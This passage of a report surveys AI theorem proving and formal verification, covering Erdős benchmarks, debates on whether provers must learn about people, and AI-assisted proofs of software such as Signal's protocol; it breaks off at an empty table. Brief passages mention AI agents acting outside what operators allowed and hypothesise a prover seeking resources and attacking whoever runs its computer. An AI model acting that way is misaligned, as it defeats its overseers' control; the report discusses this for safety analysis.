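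Scores on these benchmarks still depend on the details of the harness as well as the model. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple loop, but better in h1 on the same budget, because h1 used its tools and stored text more efficiently.

These results pose a problem for the proposal to build provers that know little about people. AlphaProof learned mostly by attempting formal problems and having Lean check its proofs, while the strongest provers of late 2026 are general models that learned mathematics along with everything else people write about. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned that developers who avoid human models might fall behind, and in theorem proving they have. It is less clear that this was inevitable, because companies have spent far more on general models than on specialised provers, and nobody has published a comparison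 in which a narrow prover had the same training budget as a general model.

### Proofs that become formal afterwards

Nexus and h1 search for proofs in Lean from the start. In much of the best-known AI mathematics, a general model instead writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and somebody formalises it later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, judged in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example is the unit distance problem, for which an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample in May.

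Autoformalisation has made it much easier to turn a written proof into one that a computer can check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had solved the main problem in one paper on its own, and output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had suggested the method of the other. The formal proofs ran to about 27,000 lines of Lean. A commercial agent, Aristotle, had failed on both papers after tens of hours. Math, Inc. used its agent Gauss to formalise award-winning human proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The result was about 200,000 lines long. Gauss started from a detailed plan prepared by people for 8 dimensions, but worked from the original paper for 24.

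OpenAI also works in this order. In August 2026 it announced solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of Astra, its next large model. According to the company's account, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments using computing time that would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and finally the model formalised each one in Lean.

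When someone formalizes a written proof, Lean checks only the formal version, and the argument in the manuscript may differ from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but readers who turn to the manuscript to understand why the theorem is true may be studying a proof that nobody has checked.

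Lean also cannot tell whether a theorem is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the catalogue, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and the executive deleted his post. A formal proof would not have prevented the mistake, because the theorems were true. Bloom was much more impressed by Astra's ten results, which he called "big news". But SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that none of them had been peer-reviewed and that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem.

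### Open problems in late 2026

Companies choose which successes to announce, so a fixed list of problems gives a better idea of what AI systems can do than announcements do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) is a benchmark of 68 problems, selected for their interest and difficulty from the 652 then open in Bloom's catalogue. An AI system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two of the problems (3%).

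Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved since then. The list includes solutions by people and by AI systems with larger budgets, so it isn't a score for AI. But a quarter of these hard problems were solved within months of the benchmark's release, which suggests that the 3% depended heavily on the limits of the test.

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 formal statements marked as open and settled eight, or 3.4%. The eight included variants of two Erdős problems, three conjectures from the OEIS and a question about whether a certain quantum state exists. The system also disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture itself two decades earlier. Nexus had solved 2.5% of its Erdős problems in May, but these percentages are a poor measure of the speed of progress because each test used a different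 list, and the easiest open problems disappear from such lists as AI systems solve them.

The newest claims are much larger. On 26 October, OpenAI said one of its models had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematical foundations of physics. The company did not release the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before deciding what to do with it.

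On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean because an ordinary version would have been too long for anyone to check. A day later the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the proof through the checker and had "full confidence" in it. No person has read the whole proof, and probably nobody ever will, but the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for any specialist to read.

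## What a theorem prover learns about people

The general models that lead at theorem proving learned mathematics from the same text that they learned how people talk, bargain and lie from. AlphaProof's training was narrower, but it also started as a language model and practised on problems that people had written. Neither is quite the prover that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. Whether anyone could build that prover depends on how information about people gets into a prover, and on how much ability the prover would lose without it.

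### The task and the feedback

In their 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about where this information mainly comes from. Garrabrant worried about safety methods such as iterated amplification, in which people break a hard question into easier ones and answer those with a model's help. Developers train the model to reproduce the combined answers, and people then use the improved model on harder questions.

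Shah at first thought the task mattered most and the method made little difference, so he expected that developers could use iterated amplification to build a very capable physics system that knew little about people.

Garrabrant replied with a thought experiment about differential equations. Suppose people solve them with a skill that isn't specific to humans, but that they can't write down as a program. They could teach a machine this skill by example while revealing little about themselves. But iterated amplification also requires them to oversee the machine's work, and their judgements reveal much more about people.

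Shah accepted this and concluded that feedback on reasoning, unlike feedback on results, necessarily carries information about people unless there is a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on them. He guessed that feedback on reasoning would increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a number he admitted making up. In a sales or marketing system it would add perhaps 1%, because the system would already contain so much.

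If this guess is even roughly right, the two positions are compatible. The task determines how much a system has to know about people, and the source of the feedback matters most for tasks that require almost no such knowledge, of which theorem proving is the extreme case.

Both men spoke of mutual information, the measure that Kumar and Garrabrant had used for audits. Donald Hobson, a member of the audience, thought it too crude. A prover that has learned that 7 is prime shares information with every mathematician who knows the same fact, and this is no help in manipulating anyone. Hobson preferred a measure that sets aside background knowledge. With S for the system, P for the facts about people, M for mathematics and H for uncertainty, it would be

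I(S; P | M) = H(P | M) − H(P | M, S)

One measure of what a theorem prover learns about people is how much more someone who already knew mathematics could work out about them by inspecting the system. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was the wrong test. He thought the right one might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody has yet defined. One obstacle is that information theory treats everything that follows from the axioms as already known, so it cannot describe a prover that gradually finds things out.

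The formula can still distinguish a proof checker from a human reviewer. Let x be a formal statement, y an attempted proof and v Lean's verdict. Since x and y determine v, I(v; P | x, y) = 0. Even a hundred million verdicts therefore add no information about people to what the problems and attempts already contained, except where bugs in Lean reveal something about its programmers. A mathematician's mark for the same proof also depends on the mathematician, so a system that trains on enough of these marks can learn what mathematicians find elegant and which steps they tend to skip.

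Lean's error messages also depend only on the file and concern individual steps, so a prover can get some feedback on its reasoning without learning about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggested that some methods designed around human feedback might work with a purely algorithmic source. Shah hoped that overseeing a system's reasoning would also help people catch deception, but Lean checks only whether each step is valid.

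### Five sources of information about people

Information about people can reach a prover through ratings, instructions, problems, proof libraries and general text. Ratings are the easiest to give up, because Lean already checks every finished proof. The main loss would be readability. A developer who wanted proofs easier to follow than AlphaProof's Putnam solution could ask mathematicians to rate them, but that would train the system on what mathematicians find convincing.

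Users can also write each problem as a formal statement instead of giving instructions in ordinary language. This need not make the prover worse at proving, but it limits who can use it and rules out hints in words. A separate general model can translate problems into formal statements, as Gemini did for AlphaProof's training problems. The prover then still does not model people, but the combined system does, and someone has to check the translations.

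The information about people in the choice of problems is harder to remove. Olympiad setters choose problems that a gifted student can solve in an hour or two, so a prover that trains on them can learn to expect a short, clever solution. But these choices carry little information about the setters. Suppose they pick each problem from 1,024 equally simple statements. Each choice then reveals at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits about them, and a million choices reveal at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Most of this would concern mathematical taste, which is not much use for manipulating people.

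A builder who wants to remove even this has to let the prover set its own problems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is harder in mathematics than in Go. The rules of Go fix the starting position and determine who has won, while those of a formal system determine whether a proof is correct but not which statements are worth proving.

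Proof libraries contain more information about people than the problems do. Besides proofs, they hold definitions, names, comments and thousands of lemmas that somebody thought useful. They are small by the standards of AI training. Poesia and colleagues mention a collection from five proof assistants of about 500 megabytes, compared with terabytes of public Python code. The lemmas show what interests mathematicians, but they also shorten proofs. A proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them, so a prover that starts without a library has to rediscover them.

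General text is by far the largest source of what a theorem prover learns about people. It includes novels, arguments, advertisements and accounts of successful frauds, along with most of what people have written about mathematics. Removing it is the most drastic step for a prover that still learns from human writing, but a few researchers have gone further and removed all human writing.

### Starting from axioms

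Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, starts as a language model with random weights, without training on any text. It makes up statements, aiming for ones it can only just prove, then tries to prove them and trains on the outcome. Most early attempts fail, but Minimo can learn from them too. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may produce a proof that 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo then trains on this proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal.

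The researchers ran the system separately on logic, arithmetic and group theory, for five rounds of 200 statements each. It improved at proving textbook theorems and solving levels of a Lean teaching game that it had never trained on. The longest proofs it found for its own statements had 11 steps in logic, 9 in group theory and 7 in arithmetic.

Minimo could not reuse the theorems it proved, so it mostly made its problems harder by making them longer. The statement with the longest proof was true, but no mathematician would have a reason to ask about it. It was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the element of a group that leaves every other element unchanged.

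Other researchers have had the same trouble with systems in which one model sets problems for another. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that the problem-setter tends to produce artificially complex theorems of no fundamental importance. They prove that if theorems are well enough connected, a problem-setter that moves among them at random can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. Because this count includes pointless theorems, they also propose a way to make the problems more diverse.

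Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, let their prover keep its theorems. It works in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "not" and "if … then", and starts with three axioms and one rule. The rule is that from X and X → Y, one may conclude Y. Even the statement that A implies A takes five moves:

```
1.  A → ((B → A) → A)                                  axiom 1
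2.  (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A))    axiom 2
3.  (A → (B → A)) → (A → A)                            rule, from 1 and 2
4.  A → (B → A)                                        axiom 1
5.  A → A                                              rule, from 4 and 3
```

The prover began with random sequences of moves. Whenever a sequence reached a theorem, the prover trained on it as a proof of that theorem, whatever the original goal had been. After each round, the program selected a few general theorems that the prover could not reliably prove again. The prover could then use each one as a single move. This library grew to 38 theorems over six rounds.

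The prover discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 that the researchers had taken from a textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning effort, proved about 7 of the 30. This comparison favours the small prover, because it made up to 8.6 million moves during training, while GPT-5 had only one attempt per theorem. Ota and colleagues do not claim that their method is generally better than a language model. GPT-5 did better when they gave it the 38 theorems as lemmas, so mathematics that a machine had found without human examples was useful to a system that had learned from people.

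Propositional logic is a tiny part of mathematics, however. A simple program can decide whether any statement in it is provable by trying every combination of true and false, although this takes a very long time for large statements. Ota and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in richer systems.

AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system that solved the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad, is better evidence that a prover can manage without human proofs. Poesia and colleagues report that it trained on hundreds of millions of program-generated geometry problems and solutions and was very good at Olympiad geometry. But it relied on a solver designed specifically for geometry, so its developers had put their understanding of the subject into the solver instead of the training data. Doing the same for mathematics as a whole would be difficult.

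### Mathematics and code without the rest

A less extreme approach could be to train a prover only on mathematics and code. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that a system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Mathematical writing falls somewhere between these two kinds of training data.

A filter can easily drop novels, news and conversations, but removing everything about people from the remaining text while leaving the mathematics intact is much harder. A textbook author who writes that "the reader may easily check" a step is guessing what readers find easy. Exercises in probability are full of voters, gamblers and patients, and game theory is largely about agents who try to anticipate one another. Code may be even harder to filter, since the program behind an online shop may contain rules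 about which discount to show a customer who hesitates, and login systems contain defences against people who guess each other's passwords.

A stricter filter would remove more of this material but also more mathematics. To test whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, researchers could train two models with the same amount of compute, one on general text and one on filtered text, and give both the same practice with Lean. They would have to compare how well the models predict people as well as how many theorems they prove, because a filter that barely reduced a model's ability to predict people would not justify any loss in theorem proving. The results in the last section cannot settle this, since the general models had more compute as well as broader training.

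Filtering also affects only what a system knows at the end of training. Shah pointed out that a powerful science system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and that it might learn very fast. Garrabrant also worried about systems that reason about agents in general, because such a system might attack whoever runs its computer without knowing that they are human. He found this less frightening than a system that models people, but still frightening.

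The table ranks the three designs from least to most information about people. AlphaProof represents the second design because it is the closest match among the well-known provers.

| Design | Human sources that remain | What such a prover has done |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from axioms | The axioms and the learning method | 9 of 30 textbook theorems in propositional logic (Ota and colleagues) |
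| Mathematics and code only | Problems, proof libraries, and whatever mathematical text and code contain about people | 3 of 6 problems at the 2024 Olympiad (AlphaProof) |
| General language model with a proof checker | All five | 6 of 6 problems at the 2026 Olympiad (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The designs with more information about people are more capable, but they also use more computing power. The gap in ability between the first two designs is so large that human mathematics almost certainly explains part of it. It is much less clear how much the novels and conversations contribute to the gap between the second and the third.

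### Shallow patterns and general reasoning

Filtering would achieve little if an AI system that became skilled at mathematics also became skilled at dealing with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, discussed this possibility in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021.

Yudkowsky thought that a machine might be able to go somewhat beyond human mathematicians without becoming a general reasoner. His example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers with a + b = c. He imagined a program that learned a huge number of relatively shallow proof patterns through self-play. It would never match people's deep understanding of mathematics, but its broad memory and deep search might be enough. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his understanding of intelligence ruled it out. AlphaProof, which combines a trained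 network with a separate search, has roughly this structure.

Human mathematicians work differently, which is why Yudkowsky had doubts. He argued that people prove theorems with the same kind of reasoning they once used to make handaxes and deal with one another. For instance, to prove a theorem, a mathematician first proves smaller ones, and people pursue other goals the same way. If a prover came to rely on equally general methods, it could apply them to people as well. Yudkowsky's analogy was that nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones.

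He still thought the risk was lower in mathematics than in most other work. An outer search like AlphaZero's might supply the direction that a human mathematician gets from having goals, without the system ever reasoning about itself.

Ngo expected a theorem prover to become superhuman without acquiring any goals about the outside world. He thought people tend to lump human abilities together because they do not know how the abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who did not know the brain has separate areas for sight and hearing would be too quick to assume that any mind with one sense had both. But he thought ignorance more often leads people to make the opposite mistake and underestimate what mathematics has in common with other thinking.

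A reader of the conversation also objected that evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so mathematicians had to reuse abilities they had for other reasons. They would have done so even if mathematics did not require those abilities. Human mathematicians are therefore weak evidence about a machine that trains on mathematics from the start. The objection does not refute Yudkowsky. Training could still produce general methods simply because they work well.

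### Transfer from mathematics to other abilities

If mathematical skill consists of general methods, a language model that practises mathematics should get better at other things. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested this by comparing models fine-tuned for mathematics, and found that only some improved in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning did much better on other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions, than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often lost abilities they had before.

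In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B with the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at every other task.

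To find out what had changed, the researchers had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy. In equal-sized samples of answers, Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Cheng and colleagues think that training mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy, so it helps on a new task if it favours strategies that work there and does harm if it suppresses them.

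They express this in a simplified mathematical model. With a single training problem x and a new problem x′, the chance of choosing strategy z changes as follows, where π₀ is the chance before training and π₁ the chance after it:

π₁(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × [ π₁(z | x) / π₀(z | x) ]ᶜ

The exponent c measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. Suppose there are only two strategies, working backwards from the goal and guessing, and the model works backwards 30% of the time on both problems. Training raises this to 90% on x. On x′, the rate stays at 30% if c is 0, rises to about 66% if c is 0.5, and rises to 90% if c is 1.

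Yudkowsky's red and blue cars correspond to a value of c close to 1. It is an open question whether proving a theorem and manipulating a person overlap in the same way. Cheng and colleagues' benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities, so their results do not settle it. But the results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, because if all mathematical training strengthened one general ability to reason, the same problems should have pushed both models in the same direction.

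This evidence is limited because both models are small by the standards of 2026, and Yudkowsky was talking about much more capable systems. Both models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing before the experiment. Practice at mathematics could make them more or less likely to use what they had learned from it about people, but the experiment cannot show whether a prover that started with no knowledge of people would learn to handle them.

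### Why developers use general models

In the 2021 conversation, Shah expected that it would usually be much easier for AI systems to learn reasoning from people than to discover it through something like evolution, and that learning from people would therefore be the best approach in most cases. Theorem proving has so far matched this expectation. Although it is one of the tasks that least require a model of people, developers still get the best results from AI systems that have one.

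The theorems and the checker are still independent of people. Lean would accept the basic Nexus agent's nine Erdős proofs even if a system trained on no English had written them. But Gemini, which wrote them, learned a great deal about people in training, and its operators cannot remove that knowledge while it writes a proof.

A team that uses a general model as a prover can therefore rely on the proof checker, but not on the model being ignorant of people. The team can accept only formal proofs of statements that people wrote in advance, and it can cut the model off from other computers. These limits matter even when the task is harmless, because AI agents working on automatically scored tasks have acted outside what their operators allowed.

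## How a program is proved correct

A team can use a prover on software under the same limits. The statement that people write in advance is then that a program does what its specification requires on every input. Testing can't establish this, because even a program that reads just 20 bytes has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, and testers can try only a tiny share of them.

### A routine that copies a message

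This routine, in the programming language C, copies a message of `len` bytes into a buffer, which is a stretch of memory with room for `cap` bytes:

```c
bool copy_message(uint8_t *buf, size_t cap,
                  const uint8_t *msg, size_t len) {
    if (len > cap) return false;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        buf[i] = msg[i];
    return true;
}
```

The routine rejects a message that is too long. Otherwise it copies bytes 0 through `len` − 1 in order and reports success.

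The routine's specification has two parts. The precondition is what the rest of the program must guarantee before calling the routine. Here, `buf` must point to `cap` bytes that the program may write, `msg` must point to `len` bytes that it may read, and the two regions must not overlap. The postcondition is what the routine guarantees in return. It returns true exactly when `len` ≤ `cap`. If it returns true, the first `len` bytes of the buffer equal the message. Otherwise, the buffer is unchanged. Without the condition for returning true, a routine that always returned false and left the buffer unchanged would meet the specification.

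Computer scientists write the claim that a program is correct as {P} C {Q}, a notation named after Tony Hoare. It means that if the precondition P holds when the code C starts, C finishes without doing anything forbidden and the postcondition Q holds afterwards. A verification tool breaks this claim into proof obligations, which are ordinary mathematical statements that together imply it.

One obligation comes from the line that does the copying. Writing to `buf[i]` is safe only if i < cap. When the program reaches that line, the loop condition guarantees i < len. The check at the top guarantees len ≤ cap, because the routine would have returned otherwise. In Lean, the obligation and its proof look like this:

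```lean
example (i len cap : Nat) (h₁ : i < len) (h₂ : len ≤ cap) :
    i < cap := by
  omega
```

Suppose the programmer forgot the check. The assumption `h₂` disappears, and the obligation is that i < len implies i < cap. That is false if the buffer holds 16 bytes, the message has 20 and i is 16, so no prover can prove it. When the program runs, the seventeenth byte would overwrite whatever is next to the buffer in memory. Whoever sends the message chooses that byte, and attackers have for decades used such buffer overflows to take control of computers.

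The programmer could instead leave out the check and add len ≤ cap to the precondition. The routine's own proof would then succeed, but each call to it would need a proof that the message fits.

The postcondition needs a separate argument because it covers the whole message, while the loop copies one byte at a time. The usual method is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. Here the invariant is that buf[j] = msg[j] for every j < i. At the start i is 0, so there is nothing to check. After the next round, the statement has to cover every j < i + 1. Earlier rounds copied the bytes where j < i, and this round copied the byte where j = i. When the loop ends, i equals `len`, so the invariant gives the postcondition.

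This argument assumes that writing to the buffer never changes the message. If `buf` started one byte after `msg`, the first write would replace the message's second byte with its first, and by the end the buffer would hold the same byte over and over. Separation logic, a standard logic for programs that change memory, expresses the assumption as

(msg ↦ m) ∗ (buf ↦ b)

Here msg ↦ m means that the memory at `msg` holds the bytes m, and ∗ means that the two regions do not overlap. A proof can therefore assume that writing to one region does not change the other.

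Computer arithmetic adds things to prove that don't arise in ordinary mathematics. Suppose each message also needs a four-byte header, and the programmer changes the check to `len + 4 > cap`. On a 32-bit machine, numbers run up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again at 0. If `len` has that largest value, `len + 4` is 3, and the check lets the message through, even though it would be correct for ordinary whole numbers. This is why, as *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) points out, a proof about a real program can require bounds that make no difference to the mathematical answer.

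### From source code to machine code

Proving something about a program in a proof assistant requires a mathematical version of the program. For C, programmers can write preconditions, postconditions and invariants as comments. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, turns these comments into proof obligations for automatic solvers or for Rocq.

For programs written in Rust, a tool called Charon extracts the program and another, Aeneas, translates it into functions in Lean. The Rust compiler already rejects most programs in which two parts could interfere with the same memory, so the translated functions mostly don't need to model memory. Microsoft uses this method for SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft turns a published standard into a formal specification, translates the Rust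 code into Lean, and proves that the two agree. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that Microsoft has released such proofs for ML-KEM, a way to agree on keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers, and SHA-3, a method for computing digital fingerprints of data.

The trusted base for a proof about source code includes the translation tool and the compiler, which turns the source into the instructions that a processor runs. Researchers can avoid trusting either tool by proving the theorem about the compiled file itself. They then need a model of the processor, which defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory, and the proof has to follow the program one instruction at a time. This takes far more work, because even the single line `buf[i] = msg[i]` becomes several instructions that work out addresses, load a byte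 and store it.

### What two landmark proofs cost

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported its verification in 2009. They proved in Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification of the kernel requires. One consequence is that this code can never overflow a buffer. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

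The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the work would cost about $4 million, or about $460 per line of C.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq. They proved that the compiled program behaves as the source program specifies, as long as the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined. In 2009, Leroy reported that the work took about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years. The compiler made up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10% and the proof 76%, so the proof was more than five times as long as the compiler. As the compiler grew, the usual estimate rose to about 100,000 lines and six person-years.

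Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that seL4 took twenty years and CompCert six, counted in person-years of labour. Hardly anyone followed these examples because so much labour costs hundreds of dollars a line, and few companies would pay that for software they planned to change the next month.

### The proof of Signal's encryption

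On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind published the largest AI-assisted verification so far. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the compiled code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

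The team verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. The program sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The team compiled it for AArch64, the instruction set of the Arm processors in most phones. The proofs leave out key generation and the parts of libsignal that the program does not use. Tom's Hardware overstated this scope when it wrote of a complete proof of the code behind Signal's encryption.

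Two parts of the protocol matter here. PQXDH is the handshake in which two phones agree on a secret, even if one is offline and has only left some keys on a server. The Triple Ratchet then derives new keys for each message. The agents proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy means that an eavesdropper cannot learn the secret from the handshake.
- Authentication means that messages really come from the person they appear to come from.
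- Forward secrecy means that somebody who steals a phone's keys on Friday cannot use them to read Monday's messages.
- Post-compromise security means that once the thief has lost access and the phones have exchanged fresh keys, new messages are safe again.

The team proved these properties in two ways. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect lock, which an attacker can open only with the key, and looks for flaws in how the protocol uses it. A computational proof allows any attacker with a realistic amount of computing power and limits the attacker's chance of success. A simplified theorem of this kind has the form

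Adv(protocol) ≤ n × [ Adv(key exchange) + Adv(encryption) ]

where n is the number of conversations and Adv is an attacker's advantage over guessing. Lean can check the inequality, but it can't check that the terms on the right are small, because nobody has proved that the underlying cryptography is unbreakable. That part remains an assumption. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that contracts and assumptions stand in for the low-level cryptographic components in DeepMind's proofs as well. According to EconoTimes, the computational proofs also cover only attackers without a quantum computer, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future attacker who has one.

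The researchers worked with one agent to write the specifications, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every one. Tom's Hardware reports that agents also drafted the Lean definitions of the AArch64 instructions, memory and a Linux process. Other agents, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck.

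The result was about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. For every line that people have to trust, there are about 250 that only a machine needs to check. Tom's Hardware splits the total into 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million about the compiled program, so more than four-fifths of the proof connects the protocol to the processor's instructions. Such totals are at best a rough measure of the work. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) mention only "over three million lines" in the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*.

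The trusted part is much shorter than the proof, but it is three times as long as seL4's C code, which is still a lot for a person to read. Another team could reuse its processor definitions to verify a different Arm program.

The whole job took four weeks. Nine people signed the paper, so it took less than one person-year even if all of them worked on nothing else. The computing bill might change the comparison with seL4, but Google declined to disclose it, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. The team also had a head start. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, had been helping Signal analyse its new protocols since 2023. In April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the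 organisation that develops Lean had launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and the whole app.

The team found no new vulnerabilities in the code it analysed. To check that the specifications could catch a real mistake, it made test versions of the program with two old bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases the agents proved that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a failed attempt to prove the program secure, because a prover can also fail when a theorem is true but too hard for it. Still, two bugs are a small test, and the team chose them knowing what was wrong.

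Chaudhuri and colleagues say they spent most of their effort on specifications. Their main lesson, as quoted in Tom's Hardware, was that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that writing specifications for real code stress-tested the published literature on the protocol.

A capable prover without human models, which would know almost nothing about people, could in principle have written the proofs. It would have left the specifications undone, and these were the larger part of the team's work. Writing them meant deciding what Signal's users need protection from and what a thief with a stolen phone might try.

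### Smaller proofs and cheaper ones

Three months earlier, a system called CryptoProver had verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal depends on. The library performs the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind many cryptographic keys. The developers' own verification had taken three people five months. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, report that CryptoProver built a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing the code that runs.

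Fifteen person-months and half a day are not directly comparable, because the two jobs were different. CryptoProver started with the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions, along with a trusted collection of specifications, axioms and facts about arithmetic. It had to work out the specifications of the internal functions and all the proofs. So the comparison shows how quickly a system can now produce proofs once people have decided what to prove. CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before.

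The estimated gain was smaller for the Move borrow checker. Move is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, and its borrow checker rejects programs that could use a piece of data after something else has moved or changed it. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore formalised the checker in Lean and proved it sound with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Lean FRO (2026) reports that the work ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. If that estimate is right, the work went four to five times as fast with AI. Claude repaired broken proofs, repeated established patterns and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and reasoning about calls between functions took two days.

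Models released later in 2026 needed less help. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) presents a small JavaScript engine. AI agents wrote both the engine and its proofs under Ebner's guidance. A first version took about ten working days, and the whole project four weeks. The result was about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, or about 75 lines of proof per line of C, more than three times the ratio for seL4. Ebner notes that a proof of that size would be too much work for people to write but is feasible for agents.

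At the salary assumed for seL4, four weeks of one researcher's time cost about $15,000, or $2.40 per line of C, excluding computing costs. Part of the difference is that Ebner proved much less about his program. His theorem covers only safety, so the engine might still calculate wrong results. The theorem states that, for every possible input and in every state the compiled program can reach, the program has either exited or can take another step. Accessing forbidden memory or running an illegal instruction would leave it unable to take that step.

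A program with a buffer overflow can still satisfy this theorem. If the seventeenth byte in `copy_message` lands in memory that the program is allowed to write, the program overwrites its own data and keeps running. Ebner acknowledges this, and rules out such errors by proving stronger facts along the way, for example that every pointer points to a live object of the right kind. Those facts appear in the proof but not in the theorem, so a reader who checks only the theorem would miss them.

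The engine is hard to verify because it contains a just-in-time compiler, which writes new machine code while the program runs. The proof therefore has to cover instructions that don't exist yet when Lean checks it. Verification also found mistakes in the original code. The engine stores pointers in 48 bits, which works only if the addresses are below 2⁴⁷, and the code did not always guarantee that.

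Outsiders cannot check any of this until Ebner releases the engine and its proofs, as planned. An AI agent wrote the report that describes them. The proof also depends on Lean's compiler being correct, because it relies on compiled calculations.

| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Human effort | What was proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
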